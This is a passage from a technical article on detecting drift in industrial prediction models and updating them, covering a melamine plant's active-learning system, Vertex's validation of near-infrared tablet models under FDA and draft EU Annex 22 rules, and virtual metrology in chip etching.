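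Setting α below 1 makes old values fade, which helps when a stream contains several drifts. It also makes the test blind to small changes. A lasting rise of 1 can lift PH by at most 1/(1 − α). With α at 0.95 this maximum is 20, and the alarm in the example still comes at the sixth sample. With α at 0.8 the maximum is 5, so PH never exceeds the alarm level, however long the drift lasts. (ADWIN, another common drift detector, compares the averages of older and newer data instead.)

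A fixed alarm level also has to match the scale of the score, which differs between T², Q and disagreement. Nikzad-Langerodi and colleagues instead used an adaptive limit, raising an alarm when PH exceeded its running mean by three running standard deviations. The same rule works for any score. However, successive values of a cumulative sum are strongly correlated, so a three-sigma limit does not give the textbook false alarm rate of about 1 in 740. A slow drift can also raise the limit along with the statistic.

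### Results on six drifts

The researchers replayed three recordings from the plant, which they called scenarios. Scenario 1 has 1,251 samples and one lasting drift, which starts around sample 650. Scenario 2 has 129 samples and three drifts, and scenario 3 has 720 samples and two. Most of the drifts in scenarios 2 and 3 were transient, meaning that the predictions became accurate again without any repair. The Page-Hinkley test gave these results with four different scores:

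| Score | Drifts detected | Detected more than 50 samples late | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee disagreement | 5 of 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Q residual | 4 of 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Estimated prediction error | 4 of 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Hotelling's T² | 3 of 6 | 2 | 2 |

The estimated prediction error comes from a standard formula and grows with the sample's distance from the centre of the training data. It is closely related to T², which probably explains why both were late twice.

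Committee disagreement did best, but it beat Q by only one drift out of six, the one near sample 200 of scenario 3. The drift times are also uncertain because company experts marked them by judgement. To allow for this, the researchers counted an alarm as correct if it came between 25 samples before the marked time and 50 samples after it. In scenario 2 the drifts were near samples 12, 70 and 100, so these windows covered the entire recording and no alarm could have counted as false.

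That leaves three drifts for a meaningful comparison. Disagreement detected two of them and Q detected one. All four scores missed the third drift, at the end of scenario 3, although the predictions were drifting severely by then. The reasoning behind disagreement therefore supports it more strongly than these counts do.

### Choosing which samples to measure

When disagreement triggers an alarm, the system starts requesting a reference measurement from the operator for any spectrum that exceeds the limit on T² or Q in at least one of the 20 models. This is a form of *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses the samples that people label. The system then adds each new measurement to the training data and refits the models. Lower limits on T² and Q lead to more measurements.

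The refit gives newer samples more weight. By default, a sample with k newer samples gets a weight of 0.95ᵏ, so the newest 60 carry about 95% of the total weight, even if the training set contains thousands of older ones. A few dozen measurements can therefore change the model substantially, but its quality then depends heavily on the quality of those measurements.

The following errors are for turbidity points between 20 and 40 °C, near the end of the reaction, where accuracy matters most:

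| Scenario | No update (°C) | Update without labels (°C) | Active selection, about 10% measured (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, lasting drift | 3.56 | 3.70 | 1.85 |
| 2, transient drifts | 2.06 | 2.01 | 2.07 |
| 3, mostly transient drifts | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.60 |

In scenario 1, active selection reduced the error from 3.56 to between 1.9 and 2.5 when the system requested measurements for 5–10% of samples. That is about 30–60 measurements, which take one to two minutes each, or at most two hours in total. Over the full range of turbidity points, the error fell from 4.73 to 2.19. Active selection also did better than measuring the same number of samples at regular intervals. The plant had actually responded to this drift by going back to monitoring the reaction by hand.

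In scenarios 2 and 3, active selection was not consistently better than measuring at regular intervals. T² and Q select the most unusual spectra, and during a transient drift these come from a state that will soon end. The model adapts to that state and can then be wrong when the process returns to normal. Measurements at regular intervals include more ordinary samples, which limits this problem. The difference was largest when the system requested few measurements, as expected when the newest samples are weighted so heavily. Scenario 2 also had little room for improvement, since the error was only about 2 °C without any update. In scenario 3 the error fell clearly, but this was due to retraining in general rather than to the choice of samples.

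When the alarm comes, operators may not yet know whether the drift will last. A lasting drift requires a new model, but if the drift is transient, they might do better to measure by hand until it passes and leave the model alone. Waiting takes some extra labour if the drift turns out to last, but the manual measurements can then serve as training data. The cause of the drift may help to predict how long it will last. For example, a new lamp stays in place, while an odd batch of raw material runs out. In *Model Maintenance*, a set of slides, Wise and Roginski advise asking what else has changed, such as a raw ingredient, upstream equipment or a process setting.

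In the 2018 study, the system updated continuously from the first alarm onward in each scenario. The missed drift at the end of scenario 3 was therefore less serious, because updating was already under way. The errors above also depend on only three alarms. The Page-Hinkley statistic for disagreement fell again when transient errors passed, so it might also be useful for deciding when to stop updating. Nikzad-Langerodi and colleagues left this to future work.

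Waiting for an alarm saved labour but hardly changed the accuracy. An earlier system at the plant retrained continually on a sliding window of recent samples and also chose samples actively. Its average error over the full range was 2.10, compared with 2.08 for the new system. The earlier system required measurements for about 12% of all samples and could need one at any time, so an operator always had to be available. The new system required measurements for 8–10% of samples, and only after an alarm.

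Like the injection-moulding system, this one puts each refitted model into use without testing it on held-out samples. Wise and Roginski find it hard to imagine that a regulated industry would be allowed to update models automatically.

### Updating without labels

Nikzad-Langerodi and colleagues also tried to update a model from new spectra alone. The model divides the space of latent variables into regions, each with its own linear formula, and blends the formulas according to how close a sample is to the centre of each region. After an alarm, the method moves the nearest centre towards each new spectrum and adjusts the width of that region. This changes how the model blends the formulas but not the formulas themselves, so it cannot correct them if a change in the lamp makes them all wrong.

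This method could not fix the model in Scenario 1. Q jumped at about sample 660, which indicates that the spectra had changed in directions that the latent variables did not cover. Finding new latent variables required new reference measurements. The 3.70 °C in the table comes from a version with a single region, which has nothing to blend and is therefore equivalent to no update.

The method reduced the error from 2.62 to 2.16 °C in scenario 3, and slightly in scenario 2. It worked best with two regions in scenario 2 and eight in scenario 3, and the error rose rapidly when there were too many. The researchers admit that cross-validation on the old data does little to help choose the number of regions, because the best number depends on the drift. A plant would therefore need labels to find it, even though the method is meant to work without them.

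The paper's overall comparison also makes the method look better than it was. It gives an average error of 2.09 °C, compared with 2.75 °C for no update, but the 2.09 °C average covers only scenarios 2 and 3. Including scenario 1 raises it to 2.62 °C.

Later methods make better use of unlabelled spectra. In *Domain-Invariant Partial-Least-Squares Regression* (2018), Nikzad-Langerodi, Zellinger and colleagues added a term to PLS that favours latent variables on which old and new spectra have similar distributions. *Domain adaptation for regression under Beer–Lambert's law* (2020) describes a related method that uses latent variables with similar covariance in both sets. This method outperformed several existing ones at adapting models from one melamine production line to another without labels. The researchers also published the plant's data, which others have since used.

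One of the latest studies to do so is by Lin, Shi and Wang (2026), in *High-Dimensional Nonsparse Regression under Covariate Shift via Importance-Weighted Partial Least Squares*. Their method gives each old labelled sample a weight:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The two densities describe how common a spectrum like x is in the new and the old data. If a certain kind of spectrum makes up 10% of the old data and 50% of the new, each old sample of that kind gets a weight of 5. The method then runs PLS on the weighted data, so both the latent variables and the regression suit current production. Lin and colleagues report that the method outperformed the alternatives they tested, both on the melamine data and in simulations.

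The weights are valid only if P(y|x) is unchanged and every kind of spectrum in current production also occurs in the old data. A new lamp could violate both conditions. The new spectra alone cannot confirm the first, so a plant would still have to measure some samples before relying on the updated model. The second is easier to check, since a very high Q suggests that the old data contain no similar spectra to weight.

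### New recipes and new instruments

Plant operators know about some changes in advance, such as a new recipe, and don't need a detector to find them. Mishra and Passos (2021), in *Realizing transfer learning for updating deep learning models of spectral data*, studied a recipe change using the published melamine data. They trained a neural network on 5,085 spectra from three recipes. Its error was 1.24 °C on held-out spectra from those recipes and 1.92 °C on a fourth recipe. After further training on labelled samples of the fourth recipe, its error on that recipe fell to 1.47 °C.

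A PLS model refitted on the old and new data together had an error of 2.46 °C, worse than one trained on the new recipe alone. The old samples outnumbered the new ones by almost three to one, which may be why adding the new data worked so badly. This supports the 2018 study's decision to give newer samples more weight. Mishra and Passos used 60% of the new recipe's samples for retraining, or about 1,800 reference measurements, while active selection needed 30–60 in scenario 1. Their study therefore shows how much accuracy a plant can recover with plenty of labels, but it doesn't show how few labels would be enough.

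If the instrument has changed, a plant may be able to correct the model without any new turbidity measurements. A technician can measure a stable object, such as a piece of glass, before and after a repair. The glass stays the same, so any difference between the two spectra must come from the instrument. Measuring the glass also helps to find the cause of an alarm. Wise and Roginski point out that a new substance and an instrument fault can both produce a high Q and poor predictions, but only the instrument fault changes the readings for the glass.

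Nikzad-Langerodi and Sobieczky (2020), in *Graph-based calibration transfer*, used three glass standards to transfer a model for the moisture content of corn from one spectrometer to another. Using public spectra of the glass from both instruments, they fitted a PLS model whose latent variables gave nearly the same scores for both sets. The error on the second spectrometer fell from 0.61 to 0.21, close to the original model's 0.20 on the first. This worked only with up to two latent variables, because the glass spectra were too simple to show further differences between the instruments. The melamine models have eight or nine, so the plant would probably need standards that resemble the resin more closely but do not change with age.

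## Suppressed predictions and slow model updates in drug manufacturing

The system at the melamine plant refits its model and uses the new version without anyone testing it first. Drug manufacturers use the same kind of near-infrared model but update it much more slowly, because a wrong prediction could let tablets with the wrong dose reach patients. *Process Analytical Technology (PAT) Model Lifecycle Management* (McDermott, 2023) describes how Vertex Pharmaceuticals maintains the models it uses to make Trikafta, its cystic fibrosis drug. McDermott, who works at Vertex, explains the procedures but doesn't report error rates or how often alarms occur.

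Vertex makes Trikafta tablets, which contain three active ingredients, on a continuous line. The line blends, granulates and mills the powder, blends it again, then presses it into tablets and coats them. Feeders weigh the ingredients as they add them, and a near-infrared spectrometer measures the final powder after the second blending.

### Suppressing a prediction

Vertex uses nine models on these spectra, three for each active ingredient. A PLS model compresses the spectrum into a few latent variables. Linear discriminant analysis, which separates groups with straight boundaries, then classifies the powder as typical, low or high for that ingredient. Typical powder contains 95–105% of the intended amount, though McDermott also gives 94.5% as the lower limit in one place. The three models are presumably one PLS model plus two discriminant models, one for each limit.

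The feeder weights provide a second estimate of the dose. If that estimate falls outside 90–110%, the line separates that powder from the rest. The near-infrared models give a warning within this wider range.

For every spectrum, the system also computes two diagnostics that correspond to the Q residual and Hotelling's T² at the melamine plant. If either exceeds its limit, the system suppresses the result and alerts the operator. Retraining does not start automatically. Staff look at trends in the results to decide whether the model needs an update.

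Suppression works well when nobody knows yet how long a disturbance will last. If powder sticks to the probe window for ten minutes, the line loses ten minutes of results and the model stays unchanged. A new supplier's filler that permanently changes the spectra would keep triggering suppressions, giving staff a reason to investigate. The melamine system would start refitting in either case if the committee's disagreement rose enough.

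Suppressing predictions leaves gaps in the data. On the Trikafta line, the feeders still provide an estimate during these gaps, but it reflects only how much powder went in. It would miss an ingredient that was weaker than labeled or a blend that separated after weighing.

The gaps also depend on the limits, which McDermott does not give. With a 95% limit on each diagnostic, the system would suppress predictions for between 5% and 10% of normal spectra, depending on how often both diagnostics flag the same ones. A plant that cannot tolerate this has to loosen the limits, and the system then makes predictions for more of the unusual spectra too.

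### Five weeks for one update

McDermott gives three examples of how the models have performed over time. In the first, an installed model produced false positives during trial runs, classifying powder as outside the typical range when laboratory tests found it within specification. The training samples had not varied enough, so Vertex added samples with more variation and adjusted the wavelength range. Redeveloping, validating and implementing the model took five weeks.

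These false positives had apparently passed both diagnostics, since the system would otherwise have suppressed them. Only the laboratory tests showed that the model was wrong. T² and Q can stay low while the predicted dose moves if a new variation changes the spectrum in nearly the same way as a change in dose.

The second example is a transfer to a contract manufacturer. Vertex had trained the models on data from one production line, which did not include the contractor's equipment. The new model's training data included samples from both lines. Vertex knew about this change in advance, as was the case with the new resin recipe at the melamine plant.

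In the third example, Vertex developed three sets of models in 2018 and began using them in production in mid-2019. By March 2023 it had updated two, and one of the originals was still in use and performing well. McDermott presents this as five years of robustness, although the model had been in production for less than four. It was also only one of three, and McDermott doesn't report how much its inputs changed during that time.

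A typical update can take up to two months. In the five weeks of the first example, the injection-moulding machine from the first section would have made about 100,000 parts, and the replay there allowed only one cycle for retraining. Much of the difference is validation. Vertex tests a new model in three rounds:

1. The model has to classify correctly a set of official samples that it has not seen, including typical, low and high ones.
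2. Staff test it on hundreds of samples covering a wider range, for which they have laboratory results.
3. They run it on all earlier production data, which now amount to tens of thousands of spectra.

The third round covers the most variation between batches, but nearly all of that powder was presumably good. This round can therefore show whether the new model raises too many false alarms, but it provides little evidence of whether the model would catch a bad blend. McDermott wants no false negatives and few false positives, so the first two rounds matter more for safety.

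A few hundred samples cannot prove that a model never misses out-of-range powder. If 100 of them are out of range and the model detects them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If only 20 out-of-range samples contain the new source of variation, the upper bound for that kind of powder is 14%. Normal production seldom yields out-of-range powder, so staff probably have to make these samples on purpose, which helps explain why an update takes weeks.

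The revised model then goes through peer review and change control, a formal procedure in which the company assesses, approves and documents a change before it takes effect. To keep such updates rare, Vertex includes variation in materials, processes, environment and instruments in the first training set. It can also schedule updates for when a new supplier or site comes online.

Between updates, the company takes extra samples outside the normal schedule and runs a yearly parallel test, which presumably compares the models with laboratory results. These checks could find concept drift that leaves the spectra looking normal. McDermott does not say how often the company takes the extra samples, so it is hard to judge how long such drift could go undetected.

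### When a change needs approval

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) non-binding guidance *Development and Submission of Near Infrared Analytical Procedures* (2021) recommends continual monitoring of both predictions and diagnostics. It includes the ability to reject outliers in what makes a near-infrared method valid, so the FDA views suppressing predictions as a normal part of such a method.

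The FDA guidance lists circumstances that may justify revising a model, but it sets no number of alarms that should lead to retraining. The circumstances are significant changes in materials, equipment or process, unusual or erroneous results, a failed routine check, transfer of the method, and a major repair of the analyser. A plant would find most of these in its own records, and only the unusual or erroneous results and the failed checks depend on monitoring.

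How the company reports a change depends on how much it could affect the method and the drug:

| Change | Reporting | One of FDA's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Major | FDA must approve it first | A new analyser that needs a new model, in a test used to release the drug |
| Moderate | A filing 30 days ahead | A new model from a new training set, for testing materials during production |
| Minor | The next annual report | A few spectra added to or removed from a release test's model |
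| Minimal | None, but the site's quality unit must approve it | A few spectra added to increase variation, with the main settings unchanged |

McDermott reports that Vertex only had to notify regulators after updating the Trikafta models, which suggests that the updates counted as minor in FDA's terms. Changing the algorithm would need prior approval, and Vertex generally does that only if it brings a significant improvement.

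Retraining a drifted model fits awkwardly into these tiers. For a release test, a change counts as minor only if the new training set is equivalent to the approved one in size, composition, distribution and variation, but a company usually retrains after drift because the old set lacked some variation. Adding a few spectra may still be acceptable, though FDA does not define "few". The more the process has changed, the more new data the model needs, and the slower the reporting route is likely to be.

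### The draft Annex 22

European regulators have proposed broader rules for AI in drug manufacturing. In July 2025, the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of inspectorates, opened a consultation on a draft *Annex 22* to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The draft covers models that learn from data and directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A PLS model that monitors the dose in a tablet seems to fit that description, though few people would call it AI.

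The draft covers only "static models, i.e. models that do not adapt their performance during use". Models that learn continuously and automatically "should not be used in critical GMP applications". This would probably exclude the melamine system, and perhaps a simple bias update that software recalculates from each new laboratory value. A company can still retrain a static model offline, test it and install the new version.

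Several clauses deal with shifted data. Clause 3.1 calls for a "comprehensive characterisation of the data the model is intended to use as input", including "all common and rare variations". The draft calls this the *input sample space*, and a process expert must take responsibility for the description before testing begins. The input sample space resembles the operating envelope of an emission model but can include conditions that are not ranges, such as the site, the equipment or the type of material.

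Under clause 10.4, the company should regularly check whether inputs are still within that space once the model is in use, and "Metrics should be defined for monitoring any drift in the input data." The draft lets the company choose the metric, the alarm level and the response. Clause 10.3 adds regular monitoring of the model's performance, which would require at least some reference measurements.

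Under clause 10.1, any change to the model, the system or the process must be "evaluated to determine if the model needs to be retested". This includes changes to the physical objects that the model uses as input, so a new supplier's powder could require an evaluation even if no detector raises an alarm. Any decision not to retest "should be fully justified".

Under clause 9.2, the provision closest to Vertex's suppression, the company should consider having a model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. But confidence is a poor substitute for T² and Q, because a model can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Suppose one score averages 0 for typical powder and −4 for low powder, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the two groups are equally common. A spectrum with a score of −10 is six standard deviations from the mean of the nearer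 group. A linear discriminant model would classify it as low, with odds of about 80 trillion to one, because it lies so far on that side of the boundary. A confidence threshold would therefore accept a result that Vertex's diagnostics would suppress.

Testing individual inputs is also not enough. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026), the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that rated the risk of manufacturing incidents. The tool was trained on data from a sterile production site, but a client also used it at a packaging site. It didn't find the words it relied on there, such as "sterile", and rated every incident as low or medium risk, including some that should have been rated high. Staff approved each rating because it looked plausible, and reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results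 by site. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

The draft would also make retraining harder, because test data must be independent of the training data. If the company splits one pool of data into both, the people who train the model must never have had access to the test portion. So after a drift, the company would have to divide its few new samples between training and testing. Vertex's third validation round might not count as an independent test under this clause, since its analysts can search the historical production data and may already have used some of them to develop the model.

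### The consultation

The EU's medicines agency reported in February that it had received roughly 1,300 comments on the draft and planned to publish the final version before 2027 (EMA, 2026). According to *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026), the agency had finished reviewing the comments by April. Many respondents wanted rules that depend on the risk of each use instead of a ban on particular technologies.

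*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that Brendan Cuddy, chair of EMA's inspectors' group, said the drafting group would consider such a change. He described it as a move away from asking whether a model is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. This alone would do little for sensor models. A PLS model is already deterministic, and the obstacle to retraining it automatically is the separate requirement that it be static.

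EMA raised that requirement at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page lists the questions for the invited experts, including "How could we accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models in Annex 22?" and how companies should validate adaptive models. Most of the other questions concerned generative AI, such as whether guardrails could contain its errors and stay effective after retraining and drift. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) allotted the longest presentation slot, 75 minutes, to validation and lifecycle management. The drafting group discussed the experts' contributions in a closed session on the second day.

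The ban on adaptive models in critical uses is still a proposal, as no final text had appeared by early December 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the final text to the European Commission, so publication could come later.

### Locked models and the cost of waiting

The main argument for locking a model is that its test results stay relevant only while the model stays the same. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, calls a validated state "a claim about continuity". If a model refits itself every day, last month's validation was done on a different model. Validation can become outdated quickly in a system like the melamine plant's, which gives most of the weight to its newest samples. A locked model also gives the diagnostics a fixed reference. If the model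 adapts to each change, T² and Q may stay low while the process moves far from where it started.

The objection to locking a model is that it can become outdated while its replacement waits for approval. Dahlgren, Macias and colleagues (2020), in *Quality & Regulatory Solutions for PAT in Continuous Manufacturing*, point out that if a continuous line cannot run without the model, production would have to stop until the replacement is approved, unless regulators accept another way of controlling quality.

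They propose two remedies. A company could register the performance a method must achieve, such as its accuracy and precision, instead of its software version and data processing. It could then change the model without a filing as long as tests confirm that performance. Or it could submit a protocol describing the planned change, the tests and the pass criteria. Once regulators approve the protocol, later updates that follow it need less review, and repetitive ones may need none. The second remedy suits retraining well because the same kind of update tends to recur. FDA's 2021 guidance mentions both options. Neither requires a model that changes in use, so both seem compatible with a static model under the draft annex.

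Faster approval would not have helped much with the Trikafta models, however, because Vertex spent the five weeks on its own development, validation and implementation and only had to notify regulators afterwards. It would help more with larger changes. A 30-day filing on top of five weeks of work would nearly double the delay, and a change that needs prior approval could take even longer.

The harm from the delay depends on the errors the old model makes. If it raises false alarms, as in Vertex's first example, the company can keep using it and pay for extra laboratory tests. If it has started to miss bad blends, the company has to stop relying on it at once, even if no new model is ready. Automatic retraining would not solve this problem, because nobody would yet know whether the new model catches those blends. Deciding to stop relying on a model is therefore more urgent than deciding to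 retrain it, and a plant can suppress the model's predictions before it has decided to retrain.

This works only if the plant has a fallback. Dahlgren and colleagues describe a chemical reactor where a sensor detects an impurity and diverts affected material to waste. The company also tests each batch in the laboratory, so a failed sensor model may waste some material but does not endanger patients. On the Trikafta line, the feeders provide the fallback. FDA advises companies to prepare contingency procedures for equipment failures, especially for measurements taken directly on the line, and the same procedures could cover long runs of suppressed results. A plant that releases its product on the model's prediction alone has no such fallback, so a slow update could stop the line.

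## Chip manufacturing models before and after equipment maintenance

Chip factories update their models far more often than drug manufacturers do, sometimes after every new measurement. They build chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, which pass through a long series of machines known as tools. One tool might deposit a thin film, and another might etch trenches into it with a plasma, an electrically charged gas. *Virtual metrology*, the chip industry's version of a soft sensor, predicts a wafer's film thickness, trench depth or other measurable properties from the sensor readings of the tool that processed it.

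Factories measure only some wafers directly. The patent *Method for evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system* (Cheng, Chen and Su, 2009) explains that measuring all of them would take many more measuring machines and slow down production. In polishing, measuring can also damage the wafer, according to *Semi-Supervised Deep Kernel Active Learning for Material Removal Rate Prediction*. A factory might therefore measure one wafer from a cassette of 25 and assume that the others are similar. If the tool develops a fault just after that wafer, 24 bad ones can follow before the next measurement.

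Between services, a tool changes slowly as its parts wear and deposits build up in the wafer chamber. When technicians clean the chamber or replace parts, the sensor readings can jump from one wafer to the next. Lynn, Ringwood and MacGearailt (2012), in *Global and Local Virtual Metrology Models for a Plasma Etch Process*, studied six months of data from one etch chamber. The readings fell into four clusters and shifted from one cluster to another at maintenance events. The average etch rate, the speed at which the plasma removes material, also differed between clusters. Within each maintenance cycle, several readings followed a pattern that repeated in the next cycle.

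The maintenance log records when a tool was serviced, so a detector isn't needed to find the date. But the log doesn't record how much the service changed the tool, or whether the model trained before the service still works.

### Two indices for unmeasured wafers

Cheng and his co-inventors proposed two indices for judging a prediction when there is no measurement to compare it with. The *global similarity index* (GSI) measures how far a wafer's readings are from the historical data:

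GSI = zᵀR⁻¹z / p

Here z lists the wafer's p readings, each standardised with its historical mean and standard deviation, and R is the correlation matrix of the readings. This is the same kind of distance as the Hotelling's T² used at the melamine plant, but it uses all the readings instead of a few latent variables.

Like T², the GSI can flag an unusual combination of individually ordinary readings. Its average over the training data is always about 1. For two readings with a correlation of 0.8, the GSI is 1.25 if both are 1.5 standard deviations above their means, but 11.25 if one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below.

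The 2009 patent sets the GSI threshold at two to three times the largest GSI in the training data, so a single odd training wafer can make the test much too lenient. In *System and method for automatic virtual metrology*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2012) instead leave out each training wafer in turn, compute its GSI from the others, average the results without the extremes, and multiply by three. This gives a threshold of 3.48 in their example.

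The formula in the 2009 patent also omits the division by p, which doesn't fit the patent's example. With 24 readings, the formula would give the 100 training wafers an average GSI of about 24, but the patent reports a maximum of about 5, so its figures probably come from a rescaled version.

The *reliance index* (RI) measures how far two different models agree. Both learn from the same data, but one might be a neural network and the other a linear regression. The index is the area shared by two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, each centred on one model's standardised prediction:

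RI = 2Φ(−d/2)

Here d is the difference between the two predictions divided by the standard deviation of the historical measurements, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Identical predictions give an RI of 1, and very different ones give an RI near 0.

Suppose a film averages 1,000 nanometres (nm) with a standard deviation of 26 nm. If the network predicts 1,010 nm and the regression 1,020 nm, the RI is 0.85. If the regression predicts 1,045 nm instead, the RI is 0.50. The threshold is the RI at the largest error the factory will tolerate. If that error is 3%, or 30 nm, the threshold is about 0.56, so an RI of 0.85 passes and an RI of 0.50 fails. A factory could get the same result by checking whether the two predictions differ by more than 30 nm, because the overlap area only puts that difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

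The system shows the outcome of both tests as a coloured light:

| | GSI below its threshold | GSI at or above its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| RI above its threshold | Green: the prediction is reliable | Blue: engineers should check the unusual readings |
| RI at or below its threshold | Yellow: the prediction may be wrong, or the second model may be | Red: the prediction is unreliable |

When the GSI is too high, engineers can look at each reading's standardised value to find which deviate most. Cheng and colleagues tried this on a cassette of 25 wafers. They adjusted the models using the first wafer, which the factory had measured, then made predictions for the other 24. Two predictions got a red light, one got a blue light and the rest got green lights. For one of the wafers with a red light, the 13th reading deviated most. The factory had not measured these 24 wafers, so we can't tell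 from this example whether the two red-light predictions were wrong.

Both indices, like committee disagreement at the melamine plant, miss changes that do not affect the sensor readings. For example, if a new part raises the etch rate by 3% without altering the readings, neither index flags the change.

The indices matter most when a controller acts on the predictions. In *run-to-run control*, software adjusts the tool's settings for the next wafer based on the results of earlier ones. Kao, Cheng and colleagues (2013), in *Run-to-run control utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index*, warn that using an unreliable prediction can be worse than using none. They built both indices into the control loop and tested it in simulations with five changes to the tool, of the kind maintenance might cause. *Gaussian process regression for virtual metrology* (2018) describes a similar controller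 that accounts for the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. In a polishing case study, it performed better than controllers that ignored reliability.

### Tuning and retraining

The 2012 patent describes an automatic system that takes the following steps for each wafer:

1. When the tool finishes a wafer, the system checks the quality of its readings. If they look abnormal, it warns the engineers but still makes a prediction.
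2. It immediately computes the prediction, the RI and the GSI.
3. If a direct measurement arrives later, the system matches it to the wafer's readings. It ignores the measurement if those readings were abnormal.
4. It compares the measurement with those of earlier wafers that had similar readings. If the new value is too far from the others, the system issues a warning and doesn't learn from it.
5. Otherwise, the new wafer replaces the oldest one in the training data, and the system tunes or retrains its models.
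6. The updated models recalculate the predictions for the whole cassette and take over for later wafers.

*Tuning* adjusts the weights of the existing models to fit the new wafer and takes several seconds. *Retraining* rebuilds the models from the whole updated training set and takes several minutes. The system retrains the models if the tool has been idle for a preset time, an engineer orders it, or a refresh flag is on. Otherwise, it tunes them.

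A bad RI or GSI changes the light, and engineers then investigate, but it doesn't trigger retraining. The idle-time rule is probably a rough way to detect maintenance, since a tool has to stop to be serviced. The rule would also trigger after an idle weekend, but the unnecessary computing would take only a few minutes.

The fourth step is risky after maintenance. It protects the model from faulty measurements, but maintenance can change the etch rate for the same sensor readings, and correct measurements then look as wrong as faulty ones. If the change is large enough, the system will reject the data it needs. Engineers get a warning, so the outcome depends on how quickly they recognise the cause.

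The refresh flag is for copying models to another chamber, and it starts on. It turns off when the errors of both models and the GSI are all below their limits for three consecutive wafers. The GSI therefore helps decide when repeated retraining can stop, but it plays no part in starting it. The errors come from predictions the system made before it saw the measurements, so this check validates the models, although three wafers is a small sample. The injection-moulding and melamine systems had no such validation step.

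Cheng and colleagues tested the procedure on a tool with six chambers that deposit thin films. They built the models on 60 wafers from chamber A and copied them to chamber F. At first the errors were too high and the GSI was extremely high. After one retraining, the errors fell below their limits of 1.58% for the neural network and 1.27% for the regression. The GSI took longer to fall, and all three conditions first held on the third to fifth wafers.

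Some of the fall in GSI was automatic, because each new wafer from chamber F joins the data that define normal. Once one wafer in 60 comes from F, the gap between the two chambers' averages can add at most about 59 to zᵀR⁻¹z for the next F wafer, however large the gap is. With five F wafers in the 60, the maximum is about 11. The error limits are therefore stronger evidence than the fall in GSI that the model has adapted.

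### Six months in an etch chamber

Lynn and his co-authors studied a chamber that etched trenches in 18,513 wafers over 18 maintenance cycles. The factory measured the etch depth of only 793 of them, or about one in 23. Etching a wafer took about five minutes, but its measurement arrived several hours later.

The researchers compared PLS, neural networks and *Gaussian process regression*. A Gaussian process predicts a wafer's etch rate from wafers measured earlier, giving more weight to those with similar readings. It also estimates each prediction's uncertainty, which grows as the wafer's readings get further from the training data.

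The researchers tried several ways of choosing the training data. One was to train a global model once on all the training wafers. To see how much the order of the data mattered, they tested global models on the latest 30% of wafers and then on wafers spread over the whole period. The second test is unrealistic because a factory can't train on future measurements.

They also divided the maintenance cycle into stages and trained a model for each, in case a freshly cleaned chamber behaved the same way every time. Another approach used a separate model for each cluster of readings. In the last approach, the *moving window*, the researchers fitted a new model to the most recent measured wafers whenever another measurement arrived. The following table shows the mean absolute percentage errors for models that use the tool's own sensors:

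| Training data | PLS | Neural network | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, tested on the latest wafers | 1.23 | 1.63 | 1.29 |
| Global, tested on wafers from the whole period | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.16 |
| One model per stage of the maintenance cycle | 1.43 | 2.01 | 1.57 |
| Global, tested on the same wafers as the cluster models | 1.79 | 2.08 | 1.77 |
| One model per cluster | 1.60 | 1.74 | 1.62 |
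| Moving window | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.14 |

Dividing the maintenance cycle into stages made the predictions worse. Lynn and colleagues attribute this to differences between the same stages of different cycles, and to each model having fewer training wafers. In the table, the cluster models predicted the same test wafers more accurately than the global model, but they did worse with data from an extra electrical sensor. One of the four clusters contained only one maintenance cycle, and no model from another cluster could predict its etch rates accurately. Maintenance can therefore put a chamber into a state that has not occurred in the factory before.

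The moving window had the lowest errors, and its best version used a Gaussian process and the last 70 measured wafers. The comparison with the global models is not entirely fair because the window models were tested on 493 measured wafers from a larger data set and had an additional input, the most recently measured etch rate. The researchers say that global models trained on similar numbers of wafers failed to stay accurate over the whole period, so the moving window probably has some advantage, but its size can't be determined from the table alone.

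### How a moving window follows maintenance

A moving window needs no shift detector because the model is refitted after every measurement. After maintenance, each newly measured wafer from the changed chamber replaces the oldest one in the training data. Refitting the best model took 26 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time, so the factory could finish long before the next wafer was ready.

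But the window changes slowly. The 793 measurements over 18 cycles average about 44 per cycle, so a window of 70 covers roughly a cycle and a half. Suppose a service raises the etch rate by 3% without changing the readings, and a simple model predicts the average of the window. After 35 new measurements, the prediction is still 1.5% too low. At one measurement per 23 wafers, those 35 measurements take about 800 wafers, or eight days at this chamber's average pace. The additional input probably helped a lot, because a model that receives the latest etch rate can respond as soon as the first measurement after the service arrives.

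Until then, the model has no data from the changed chamber. Dozens of wafers may pass through, and the average error is a poor guide to the model's accuracy on them. The test period contained roughly 11 services, so only about 11 of the 493 test wafers were the first measured after a service. An error of 5% on each of these would have added just 0.1 percentage points to the average.

Three of the four clusters contained several maintenance cycles, which means that a chamber can return to an earlier state. By then, a moving window may have dropped all the wafers from that state, so its model would have to learn the state again from new measurements. A stored cluster model could be used immediately. Lynn and his co-authors expected such reuse to become more practical with more data, but they couldn't conclude that cluster models were better overall.

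Forgetting happens even when the tool hasn't changed. If the factory rarely uses a setting, the window may contain no examples of it when it is next needed. The window also never raises an alarm, so engineers may not notice that maintenance has gone badly, because the model learns to predict the new, possibly worse, etch rate.

### Choosing which wafers to measure

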